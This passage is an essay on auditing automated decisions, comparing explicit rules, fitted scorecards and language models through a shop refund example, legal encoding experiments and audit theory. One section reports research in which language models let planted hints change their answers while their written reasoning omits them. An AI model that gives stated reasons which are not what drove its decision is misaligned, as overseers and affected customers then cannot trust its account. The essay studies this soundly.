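# Explicit rules and learned models in accountable automated decisions

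## Explicit rules, learned models and what an audit checks

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to produce the information on which an official or employee bases a decision. Governments and companies use it for welfare, housing, credit, immigration and hiring (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*). An organisation can build such a system by writing its rules as explicit constraints, which people can read and a program executes exactly as written, or by training a learned model, whose decisions come from parameters fitted to data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are learned models.

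A common argument for explicit constraints is that they make decisions easier to audit, because a reviewer can look up the rule. Auditability is how reliably and easily a reviewer can establish why a system reached a decision and whether that decision followed the governing rules. How much a written rule helps depends on which part of the decision the reviewer is checking.

### One refund policy, three systems

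A shop refunds an item if the customer returns it unused within 30 days, and makes an exception for hardship. A clerk can apply that sentence as it stands. A program can't, so somebody has to carry out a formalisation, which means translating the text into logic or code that a machine can execute. One result would be:

```
R1: refund if days_since_delivery <= 30 and item_unused
R2: refund if hardship
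R3: otherwise refuse
```

The programmer has settled points that the sentence leaves open. The 30 days run from delivery, though the shop might have meant the order date. Hardship waives both the deadline and the requirement about the item's condition. Anyone who reads the three lines can see these choices and object to them.

A solver, a program that derives what follows from formal rules and facts, then handles each case. For a coat delivered on 3 March and returned unworn on 26 March, it records "23 days, unused, R1, refund". This record is the derivation, the chain of rules and facts that led to the solver's answer. The reviewer has the rule, the facts and the derivation, and can run the case again.

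Exceptions to exceptions work the same way. Suppose the shop allows only one hardship refund per customer per year. Write A for "in time and unused", B for "hardship" and C for "already had a hardship refund this year". The customer gets the money exactly when A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) is true, that is, when A holds, or B holds and C does not. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compile "unless" clauses in immigration and insurance rules into formulas of this shape. They also attach to each rule a reference to the clause it came from, so that a reviewer can go from a decision to the rule and from the rule to the statute. (They work for Aethis, a company that is piloting this software.)

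Now suppose the shop gives a few years of refund records to a statistician instead. One product could be a scorecard. In a scoring system, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes it, each feature of a case adds points and the program compares the total with a threshold. An invented one for the shop, with a refund at 6 points or more:

| Feature of the request | Points |
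|---|---|
| Within 30 days of delivery | +4 |
| Item unused | +3 |
| Customer reports hardship | +2 |
| More than three refunds in the past year | −2 |

This is an interpretable learned model, fitted to data but simple enough to read. The reviewer can see every weight and add up any case by hand, which reveals two results that are nowhere in the policy. A customer who has had four refunds this year and returns an unused coat on day 10 scores 5 and gets nothing. Hardship is never enough to get a late return refunded, because 3 plus 2 is also 5. Presumably staff used to decide that way, and the fitting procedure reproduced the pattern.

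Explicit rules and learned models can look alike. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a three-rule model for predicting rearrest that looks like a rule of thumb somebody wrote, although an algorithm found it in data. Rudin argues for such models on the grounds that they supply their own explanations, which are faithful to what they compute. Explicit rules and learned models differ in what they are built to match. The programmer wrote R1 to represent a sentence in the policy, and a reviewer can check it against that sentence. The statistician fitted the scorecard to past decisions, and any match with the policy is a by-product.

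Rule lists and additive models become harder to follow as they grow (*How Simple Can It Get?*, 2026). Hand-coded rules have the same problem, since they can run to thousands of intersecting conditions, more than anyone can hold in mind (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, 2026).

A language model needs neither the formalisation nor the refund records. The shop supplies its policy as text, along with the case and a list of possible answers, and the model picks one. *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules* (Liu, Sun and Wang, 2026) describes a model built for this purpose by training Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters, on reference answers for six retail tasks. Each possible answer gets a letter, the model scores all the letters in one pass without producing any reasoning text,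 and the program returns the answer with the highest score. In the paper's refund example, a $60 refund against a refundable balance of $80 should go through if the checks on ownership, permission, currency and disputes succeed. If the permission status is unknown, the system should ask for information. If there is a dispute freeze, it should abstain, which means declining to decide and sending the case to a person.

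On 241 synthetic cases of this type, the trained model matched the reference answer 87.55% of the time, up from 54.36% before training. Across all six tasks, it scored 96.08% on new cases from the source that supplied much of its training data, but 77.08% on cases written separately. A shop with its own policy would probably get results closer to the second figure.

The reviewer of such a system has the inputs, the scores and the answer. Because the input includes the policy in plain language, the system can look more open than it is. The shop knows which text went in but cannot tell whether that text determined the answer. Rystrøm and colleagues class language models as "black-box" systems, whose logic even experts struggle to inspect, so audits have to test their behaviour. A reviewer might change the return from day 29 to day 31, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the answer changes.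 Liu and colleagues ran tests of this kind. When they reworded a case without changing its meaning, the answer changed in 7 of 719 pairs.

Many language models will also give reasons when asked, and a reviewer will want to know what those are worth. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this through prediction. If a model refuses a refund "because the item was used", an observer who believes the explanation should expect the same request with an unused item to succeed. They showed other language models a decision and asked them to predict the first model's answer to a slightly altered case, with and without its explanation. They then computed

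NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. Over 18 models and 7,000 altered cases, the result ran from 11% to 37%. So the explanations carried real information. But between 5% and 15% of them were bad enough to lead all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

The test cases were yes-or-no judgements about matters such as heart disease and staff turnover, with no written policy to apply, and the observers were models, so the figures may not hold for a human reviewer at a refund desk. Other work suggests the same conclusion, however. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that prompting can make a model's explanations of itself look more human while making them less faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation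 may alter the decision being explained. A model's stated reasons are evidence about how it behaves, but they are much weaker than a derivation, which is the computation itself.

### Systems that combine the types

Many systems combine explicit rules with learned models. The shop could have a language model read the customer's email and fill in `item_unused` and `hardship`, then let R1 to R3 decide. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) divides the work this way, using a language model to relate the case to the policy and formal logic to derive the result. It also separates objective conditions, such as the weight of a bag, from conditions that rest on belief, such as whether a message is meant to cause harm. In the refund policy, the date is objective and hardship is largely a matter of belief. Once the program receives `hardship = false`, the derivation is exact, but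 how the model arrived at `false` is as opaque as before.

A language model can also write the rules, which ordinary code then executes. In *interwhen* (2026), a model reads a retail policy that allows refunds for cancelled orders only to the original payment source, and writes a function that checks whether the refund account matches that source. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) stresses that such code gives the same output on every run and that a person can inspect, change and rerun it. Someone still has to check whether the model wrote the right rule.

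### Four questions for an audit

An audit is a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards fixed in advance, according to Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*. For the refund system it has to answer four separate questions:

1. Did the system follow its own rules?
2. Do those rules match the organisation's policy?
3. Were the facts right?
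4. Is the policy itself lawful and fair?

Financial auditors have long tested a control's design separately from its execution. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, has them test whether a control would meet its purpose if staff operated it as prescribed, and whether it is operating as designed. The standard ranks asking people as the weakest form of evidence, and never enough by itself to conclude that a control works. Observation and the inspection of documents provide stronger evidence, and performing the control again provides the strongest.

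By that ranking, explicit constraints do very well on execution. Anyone can work through R1 to R3 on paper or add up the scorecard. Running the language model a second time shows only that it gives the same answer again. Apart from its parameters, the model has no rule that the reviewer can compare the answer with, so the reviewer has to judge each case directly against the policy. Asking the model for its reasons seems a lot like asking staff for theirs.

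Even if a rule engine applies its rules perfectly, an auditor needs a log of the facts those rules depend on. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows three verdicts when a record is checked against a policy: comply, violate and undecidable. If the shop logs every refusal but not the delivery dates, the verdict on whether it kept to the 30 days is undecidable, however many other events it logs.

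It is harder to check whether the rules match the policy, and a solver cannot guarantee that they do. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that executing a badly formalised rule produces "incorrect but deterministic results".

An encoding error is a case where the encoded rule gives a different answer from the rule it is meant to represent. If the programmer types `< 30` where the policy requires `<= 30`, the system wrongly refuses a customer who returns an unused coat on day 30.

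A coverage gap is a case, or part of a policy, for which the encoding contains no rule. Suppose the programmer leaves out R2 because nobody at the shop could define hardship, and a customer whose house has flooded writes in on day 41. The program has no rule about the flood, so the outcome depends on R3. If R3 makes the program abstain whenever a customer pleads special circumstances, a person takes the case. If R3 makes it refuse everything that R1 does not cover, the gap becomes an encoding error, and the derivation looks like any other.

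*interwhen* makes the same distinction between soundness (the check agrees with the rule on all inputs) and completeness (every rule has a check). Vague wording makes failures of both kinds more likely. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which uses language models to turn policy documents into machine-readable rules, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language may produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

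A reviewer could look for these faults by comparing the code with the policy, and readable rules should help with this. Yet Simpson and colleagues, who have good reason to promote readability, rely mainly on test cases written by subject experts and treat human reading of the rules as optional. Test cases work just as well on a language model. If reviewers rely mainly on testing in practice, explicit constraints have a smaller advantage for finding these faults than it first appears, and that advantage depends on how well people can spot a wrong rule by reading it.

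Facts can be wrong under any system. If a warehouse worker sees an open box and wrongly records the coat as used, R1 fails and R3 applies, even though the derivation is correct. The risk of a wrong fact grows with the number of inputs. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, which needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, over half of the forms contain a mistake. With the shop's three inputs, the same error rate would put a mistake in about 3% of cases. This favours short rules, whether a person wrote them or an algorithm fitted them.

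The last question concerns the policy, and a system can fail on it after passing every other check. In the United Kingdom, a shop must offer a full refund on a faulty item, according to the government's guidance *Accepting returns and giving refunds*. Neither R1 to R3 nor the policy they encode mentions faults, so the encoding is faithful but some of its refusals are unlawful. Online customers may also cancel within 14 days of receiving an item without giving a reason, and may take it out of the box or try it on, much as they would in a shop. If a programmer treats "unused" as "unopened", the system would refuse some of these customers. The law doesn't require a shop to have a returns policy for goods bought in person that have no fault, but a shop that has one must follow it, as Which?'s *I want to return my goods, what are my rights?* explains. A mismatch between code and published policy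 can therefore be a legal problem in itself.

Whether a rule is fair is harder to judge from its text than whether it is lawful. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it may still exclude women on maternity leave. To detect this, a reviewer needs outcome data showing who was refused, whether the system uses explicit rules or a learned model.

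### Auditability is not accountability

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For automated decisions, then, accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences or order a remedy. Sources differ on how auditability relates to accountability. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) treats auditability as one component of accountability, while Nian and colleagues call it a precondition, at least for AI systems that act on their own. Bovens's definition is useful because it places the duty on a party and treats the properties of the software separately.

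In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled on a refund dispute in which a chatbot had contradicted another page of the airline's website. A passenger had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but the other page ruled out claims after travel. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told the customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

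Nobody audited the chatbot, and the airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system it was. The tribunal could still decide the case because it had a screenshot, the published policy and a party that had to answer. The dispute was easy because the wrong statement was in writing. If the airline had refused the claim with a score and no reason, the passenger would have had much less to show the tribunal. A shop can fail in the opposite way, by publishing R1 to R3 but giving a refused customer no one to complain to. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that the trouble with a decision often starts outside the model, in the purpose the organisation chose for the system or the assumptions its designers made. They therefore want organisations to keep records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to dealing with its effects, for explicit rules as much as for learned models.

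## The arguments for and against deciding by written-out rules

The case for explicit constraints rests on how a solver works. The solver's derivation is the actual cause of the decision, the owner of the rules can change one without retraining anything, and a program can search the rules for contradictions and gaps before anyone uses them. Reasoning alone can establish what a reviewer could learn from a written rule, but someone has to measure how often programmers encode a policy wrongly and how often reviewers notice, because both depend on people.

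### Derivations and stated reasons

In an early demonstration at Imperial College London, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981, which defines British citizenship, into rules in the logic programming language Prolog. In their example, a user asks whether Peter, born in the UK on 3 May 1983, was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts the user for the facts it needs, such as who Peter's father is, and answers yes. The user can then type "how" to see the rule the program applied and the conditions it established: Peter is alive, he acquired citizenship at birth, and there is no record of him losing it. Typing "how" again gives an explanation of each condition in turn.

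Nothing else affected the answer. If Peter's file had also contained a warm letter from a member of parliament, it would have made no difference, because no rule mentions letters.

A language model would read the letter along with everything else. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text is not necessarily a derivation of the answer. To test it, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) illustrates a typical failure, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. In that paper's terms, information should flow from the prompt to the reasoning and from there to the answer. The reasoning has to determine the answer (sufficiency), include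 everything in the prompt that bears on the answer (completeness), and be what the model actually uses (necessity), conditions that a solver's derivation meets by construction.

Measurements of how faithfully language models report their reasoning vary widely. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models disclosed a hint they had used in only 1% to 20% of cases. The same review reports that Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights and found faithfulness rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Some of the variation may come from the scoring, since *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that the measured rate is sensitive to the classifier that labels the reasoning.

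Zaman and Srivastava argued in 2026 that an account that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because the model has a limited budget for reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes this view in its survey. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but also that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A refund decision takes two or three steps, so a capable model could probably make it without writing anything down, and the evidence of faithfulness may not apply.

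Training can make a model's reasoning more or less faithful. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, faithfulness falls by 10 to 14 points while accuracy holds, according to work reviewed in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. Other researchers reward faithful reasoning directly.

An auditor can check a single case with the method in *Position* (2026), by changing the factor that the model's reasoning gave as decisive and running the model again. If the stated reason for refusing a refund was a late return, and the model still refuses when the auditor enters an earlier return date, that reason was wrong. If the model grants the refund, the date mattered, but the auditor still doesn't know whether something else in the customer's email did too.

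### Changing a rule

To extend the refund period from 30 days to 60, a programmer edits one number in R1. The statistician with the scorecard must either adjust the points by hand or wait until staff have applied the new policy long enough to produce records of decisions. Written-out rules therefore have an advantage over models that learn the policy from data. The advantage is smaller over a language model that receives the policy as text, because the shop can edit that text just as quickly. But the programmer knows that the edit to R1 affects only unused items returned between day 31 and day 60 by customers without hardship. The owner of the language model would have to test whether other answers also changed.

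Large sets of rules can be hard to change. Sergot and colleagues began with a simple rule for who is a parent, but then found that a man is legally the "father" only of his legitimate children, and that children can become legitimate when their parents marry. The rule for parenthood therefore needed a date, and the team had to change every other rule that mentioned parents. They wrote that once they had hundreds of rules, the ease of a change was "largely a matter of luck".

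### A table with one gap and one conflict

Suppose four managers each contribute a line to a new refund table for the shop. A dash means that the condition doesn't matter.

| Rule | Within 30 days | Unused | Hardship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | yes | yes | – | refund |
| T2 | – | – | yes | refund |
| T3 | no | no | – | refuse |
| T4 | no | – | no | refuse |

Each line looks sensible by itself. Three yes-or-no conditions produce 2³ = 8 kinds of case, so a program can try them all:

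| Within 30 days | Unused | Hardship | Matching rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | T1, T2 | refund |
| yes | yes | no | T1 | refund |
| yes | no | yes | T2 | refund |
| yes | no | no | none | **gap** |
| no | yes | yes | T2 | refund |
| no | yes | no | T4 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | T2, T3 | **conflict** |
| no | no | no | T3, T4 | refuse |

The managers forgot the customer who returns a used coat in time and is not in hardship. They also disagree about the customer in hardship who returns a used coat late. With 20 conditions there would be about a million combinations, still few enough for a computer to check one by one. With 60 there would be more than 10¹⁸, so a solver would work on the formulas instead. It would check whether any case can satisfy both T2 and T3, and find that hardship ∧ late ∧ used does.

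Somebody at the shop then has to decide what should happen in those two cases. But a programmer can also make both warnings disappear without deciding anything. If the program stops at the first matching line, T2 applies instead of T3 because somebody typed it earlier. If the table ends with "otherwise refuse", every case has a rule. R1 to R3 have this form, so the search would give no warnings about them even if nobody had thought about used coats.

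Learned models don't have gaps of this kind, because they return an answer for every case. A reviewer could learn a lot by listing the scorecard's results for all sixteen combinations of its four features. But every total falls on one side of the threshold or the other, so the results wouldn't show which cases the shop had never considered.

### Errors that a check against the rules cannot find

Even a table without gaps or conflicts can misstate the policy. Let P be the set of cases in which the policy grants a refund, E the set in which the encoded rules grant one, and D the set in which the system paid one. An auditor compares D with E to check whether the system followed its rules. Cases that the rules wrongly refuse are in P but not in E, and cases that they wrongly grant are in E but not in P. Comparing D with E reveals neither kind of error, however many cases the auditor checks.

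At the shop whose programmer typed `< 30` instead of `<= 30`, twelve of 1,000 returns are unused coats that came back on day 30 from customers without hardship. The system refuses all twelve, as its rules require, so the auditor finds all 1,000 decisions correct. To discover the error, somebody has to decide cases from the policy itself. A reviewer who does this for 100 randomly chosen returns has about a 72% chance of including at least one of the twelve.

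A reviewer who chooses to check day 30 needs only one test. The same test works on a language model, since the policy text mentions 30 days whichever system applies it, but a pass shows more about the code. R1 treats all items alike, so if it handles a coat correctly on day 30, it handles shoes correctly too, whereas a language model might get the coat right and the shoes wrong.

Sergot and colleagues found a worse error in their own work. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as a citizen "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats a statement as false when it can't prove it, which programmers call negation as failure. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that the baby had a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby had none. It then treats the contrary as shown and does not grant citizenship. The program has followed its rules exactly,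 but the outcome is the opposite of the Act's intended result. The team corrected this by counting the contrary as shown only after the user has identified both parents and neither qualifies.

They found this by thinking about the case and doubted there was a better method. A program can derive conclusions rigorously from its rules, but "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves", so they worked by trial and error. Experiments in encoding written law have since measured how often such errors happen.

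The same close reading turned up an omission in the Act. If someone later identifies a foundling's parents and neither qualifies, the grounds for citizenship disappear, but the Act has no provision for withdrawing it. Officials who had worked on the Act saw the program in January 1984 and said that such a tool could help with drafting. It may well be more useful for drafting than for deciding individual cases, because a drafter can still change the law.

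### Leith's objection

The project also provoked an attack from Leith in 1986, in a tone that Leith later conceded was "less measured" than it might have been (*The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, 2010). The central objection was that lawyers argue for rival readings of a statute, judges choose between them, and its meaning keeps shifting as people use it, so there is no stock of agreed rules to program. A program fixes one reading. A barrister told Leith and a co-author that in licensing "every single word of the statute has been defined in various authorities". Leith found it ludicrous to imagine two litigants waving printouts at a judge, each showing a result in favour of the litigant who held it.

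Sergot and colleagues had claimed less than this implies. They said they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning, and they chose an Act that had no case law yet. They left vague phrases in the Act, such as "good character", as conditions, so the program would answer that Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character. Against such a modest program, Leith's objection matters mainly where an outsider can overrule the organisation's reading. The shop can decide for itself what "unused" means in a refund it offers out of goodwill, but it can't decide what consumer law means.

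Leith's complaint about the logic is weaker. Leith accuses the team of confusing "if" in a program with a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened. The team used "if" to state definitions and treated the Act's counterfactual clauses as a separate problem. It wrote additional rules for people who would have become citizens had they not died, and called this work "extremely tedious".

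Leith also argues from history. MYCIN, a medical program, worked in the laboratory, but doctors did not use it on the wards, and a sentencing program for magistrates never got past demonstrations. These cases give good reason to doubt that professionals wanted such tools, but they are poor evidence about whether a reviewer can audit one.

### Open texture, rules and standards

Leith blames some of the enthusiasm on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose book *The Concept of Law* had encouraged lawyers to see law as mostly settled rules. But Hart also provided one of the best arguments against encoding everything. In the book's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart (1961) imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle or a pair of roller skates is one. Hart calls this indeterminacy at the edges of general terms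 "open texture".

Better definitions wouldn't remove it, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and so their aims are incomplete too. When an electric toy car turns up, nobody has yet decided how much quiet to give up for children's play. If lawmakers fix the meaning of "vehicle" beforehand, they settle such questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

Code needs a value for every condition it uses. R1 can't run until `item_unused` is true or false, even for a coat that the customer wore to one dinner. The programmer can write a definition, which settles the question out of public view, or make the program abstain and refer the case to a person. The second option is more honest, but the derivation then records only that a member of staff said no.

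Hart thought rules work well where hardly any circumstances would change our minds, as with killing, and where people mainly need one clear answer, as with which side of the road to drive on. A 30-day deadline is a rule of the second kind. Standards such as a fair rate, a safe system of work or reasonable care are at the other extreme, and legislatures leave agencies or courts to work out what they require.

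Learned models have this problem too. Hart compares a stated rule with teaching by example. A father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do the same, and the boy has to guess whether it matters which hand his father used. A model fitted to past refunds has to generalize from examples much as the boy does. It will decide about the coat worn to dinner based on some resemblance to earlier cases, and the shop can't look up in advance which resemblance will count.

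Whether to fix the content early is also a question of cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines the difference by timing: lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create. Standards usually cost more to apply, both for the people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator. If F is the cost of drafting and c the cost of each decision, a rule is cheaper once the number of cases n satisfies

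n > (F_rule − F_standard) / (c_standard − c_rule).

Suppose the shop needs 60 hours to write a detailed hardship rule and 4 hours to write the standard "refund in cases of genuine hardship", and each decision takes 0.1 hours under the rule and 0.5 hours under the standard. The rule saves time overall after 140 cases. These invented figures leave out the consequences of wrong decisions, which could easily reverse the result if hardship cases differ a lot from one another.

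Kaplow separates when criteria are set from how detailed they are. A shop's "No refunds after 30 days" and a three-page list of hardship grounds are both rules, one simple and one complex. A rule that denies refunds to the wrong customers may be too simple, and the shop can add lines to it. But the shop wrote the rules out so that people could read them, and each added line makes them harder to read.

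These arguments imply that a policy is hard to encode if it relies on words that require judgement, covers rare and varied cases, balances aims that nobody has ranked, or depends on meanings that a court may revise. The shop's deadline and its annual cap on hardship refunds have none of these features, but deciding what counts as hardship involves most of them. A ban on "abusive" returns would probably be even harder to encode.

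### Explanations for the people who set the criteria

A programmer who turns "hardship" into a list of grounds is making policy, even if nobody intended it. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that debates about explanation focus too much on the person who receives the decision. In large decision systems, agenda setters choose the goals, rulemakers turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to cases. At the shop these might be the directors, the refunds manager and the staff at the desk. They all need explanations from one another, and an inscrutable model makes these harder to give. As a result, it is harder to judge whether the criteria will suit unusual cases, and harder for data scientists and subject experts to work together.

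For example, the refunds manager can show the directors that T2 and T3 conflict, and they can settle the point in a minute. If a model had learned the same disagreement from old refund records, nobody would know it was there. This may be the strongest argument for explicit rules, because it holds even if nobody audits any decisions.

Strandburg argues that organisations can still explain an opaque model's purpose, design and use, and that this information can serve many of the same purposes as the reasons traditionally given for a rule. Strandburg does not conclude that organisations should give up opaque models.

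### Readable models fitted to data

An organisation that mainly wants readability does not have to write the rules itself, because a learned model can also be readable. Rudin argues that a readable model is usually as accurate as an unreadable one when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. COMPAS, the commercial score for predicting reoffending, does no better than a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, Rudin's team found that the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read a model improved the predictions much more, because the team could find faults in the data and drop false assumptions.

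Rudin objects just as firmly to keeping the opaque model and building a second one to explain it. If the second model agreed with the first on everything, nobody would need the first. If it agrees 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong. Even if the two models always gave the same answers, they might use different factors. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

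Judges are meant to combine the COMPAS score with the facts of the case. The score ignores the seriousness of the current charge, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the score came from a three-rule model, they would see the omission at once.

For predictions, fitting rules to data seems better than writing them by hand. Nobody has a policy that determines who will be rearrested, so a hand-written rule would be a guess, while a fitted one at least reflects evidence. But the shop already has a policy for refunds, and a model fitted to past refunds reproduces what staff did, including their mistakes. Rudin's evidence on accuracy also comes mainly from structured data, whereas a customer's email about a flooded house is unstructured text.

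### Auditing by testing

A more radical view is that auditors don't need to read anything. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them submit any input and see the output while the company keeps its code and data secret. The same audit works on any kind of system and still works after the company replaces it. Auditors can run it before launch, on cases that have never happened. They also know that their findings are about the system they tested. This matters because a shop could hand over a perfect copy of R1 to R3 while its website ran an older version, and only a test on the website would reveal it.

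Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor might presume that the shop wrongly refuses no more than 1% of valid claims, and then submit 200 valid claims. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the shop would refuse six or more of them about 1.6% of the time, so an auditor who fails the shop at six refusals accepts that much risk of failing it unfairly. Like a legal presumption, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The presumption is generous in this example, because a shop that wrongly refused 2% of valid claims, twice the limit, would still pass about 79% of the time. The auditor could catch such a shop more often by submitting more claims.

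Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a system and see its outputs. No one can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of, and auditors miss rare failures. They also can't test components separately, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which covers the model's parameters and internal computations and lets auditors retrain it. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

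The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices and may not supply what a person needs for legal recourse. But they doubt that auditors often need full access. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny.

Explicit rules make this dispute much easier to settle. An auditor with white-box access to R1 to R3 has only three lines to read, whereas a language model consists of billions of numbers that take specialist tools to interpret. A failed test is also more useful, because the auditor can follow the derivation to the line that needs changing. But somebody still has to work out the right answer to each test claim, and written rules don't make that any easier.

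### Records of the whole process

The last alternative to explicit rules is what Cobbe and colleagues call reviewability, which focuses on the whole decision process instead of the decision logic. They take it from English administrative law, in which a court examines how a public body reached its decision, from the first steps to the consequences. A derivation covers only one step of that process, so it doesn't show why the shop chose 30 days, who approved the definition of hardship, whether anyone tested it, or what happened to the customers who complained.

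Organisations often lack this information because nobody thought to record it, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. Focusing on either the model or the rules can make this worse. For example, a company that publishes its code may feel it has done enough.

Publishing everything isn't a solution either. Bovens distinguishes accountability to elected representatives, courts, regulators, professional peers and the public, and each of these needs different information. Too much material, or material in the wrong form, can hide what matters, whether or not anyone intends it. A refused customer who wants a one-sentence explanation could easily miss it in a solver's complete log of every rule it tried for every customer. Incomplete records, however, can lead investigators to blame the wrong part of the process.

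A reviewer can learn from complete and well-chosen records who approved `< 30` and when. But the reviewer has to compare the code with the policy, or try a return on day 30, to discover that it should have been `<= 30`.

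## Experiments in turning written law into code

Researchers measure encoding errors by having people or language models turn a legal text into coded rules, then comparing those rules with settled case law, other coders' rules, a government's own software or records of real decisions. The results vary widely, partly because each comparison reveals different errors.

### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy law

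In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 25 participants in 15 teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool that collects information about people's debts and gives them advice. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student who had professional legal experience.

Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the excerpt lists three kinds that survive it: debts from fraud or embezzlement, child support and alimony, and money owed for education. Education debts can be cancelled if repaying them would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents. Courts agree that each kind of debt must be considered separately, so someone with a student loan and a child support debt should get advice on both.

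Courts disagree on what undue hardship means. In most of the country, debtors must pass the *Brunner* test by proving that they couldn't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Two federal appeals courts use a more lenient test, under which they consider any relevant circumstance.

Escher and colleagues ran each tool on invented debtors with different combinations of debts. Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice on the three kinds of debt. One came from the six teams with a law student and the other from the nine teams without. The experiment shows that adding a legal expert to a team is not enough to ensure correct and complete advice, but it included too few teams to show that legal experts make no difference.

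One error turned up in several tools. The teams believed that a person who owed money for fraud could get rid of the debt by enrolling in school. They had read the separate items in the statute's list as conditions on one another. In simplified code (not the teams' own), the difference is:

```
what the law says:    fraud_debt_survives = has_fraud_debt
what the teams read:  fraud_debt_survives = has_fraud_debt and not in_school
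```

If a debtor owes $8,000 for embezzlement and also has a student loan from going back to college, the tool wrongly reports that bankruptcy will cancel the $8,000. It gives the right answer for a debtor with only a fraud debt or only a student loan, so a tester would find the error only by trying both together. Three kinds of debt allow only eight combinations, which anyone could try in a few minutes.

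One pair followed the text as they understood it even though the result seemed odd to them. One of them said it "doesn't seem right. But that seems like what it's saying". Other teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy. Their tools ended the questions there, so a user who also had a student loan might never learn about the hardship exception.

The law students made no such mistakes when they talked about the law directly. The errors arose when they passed their reading of it to the programmers. In five of the six mixed teams, the law student did this with a written outline or a flowchart. Several outlines didn't show whether a "yes" ended the questionnaire or led to the next question, and one flowchart stopped as soon as the user reported a fraud debt. When a law student pointed out that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer replied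 that any problem must lie in the written questions, and they left the tool as it was.

### A stricter hardship test

None of the nine teams without a law student recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six repeated the phrase and left users to judge whether it applied. Two copied a definition from disability law, where it refers to hardship for employers. One left hardship out, so its tool's output for every student debtor was that bankruptcy would not cancel the loan.

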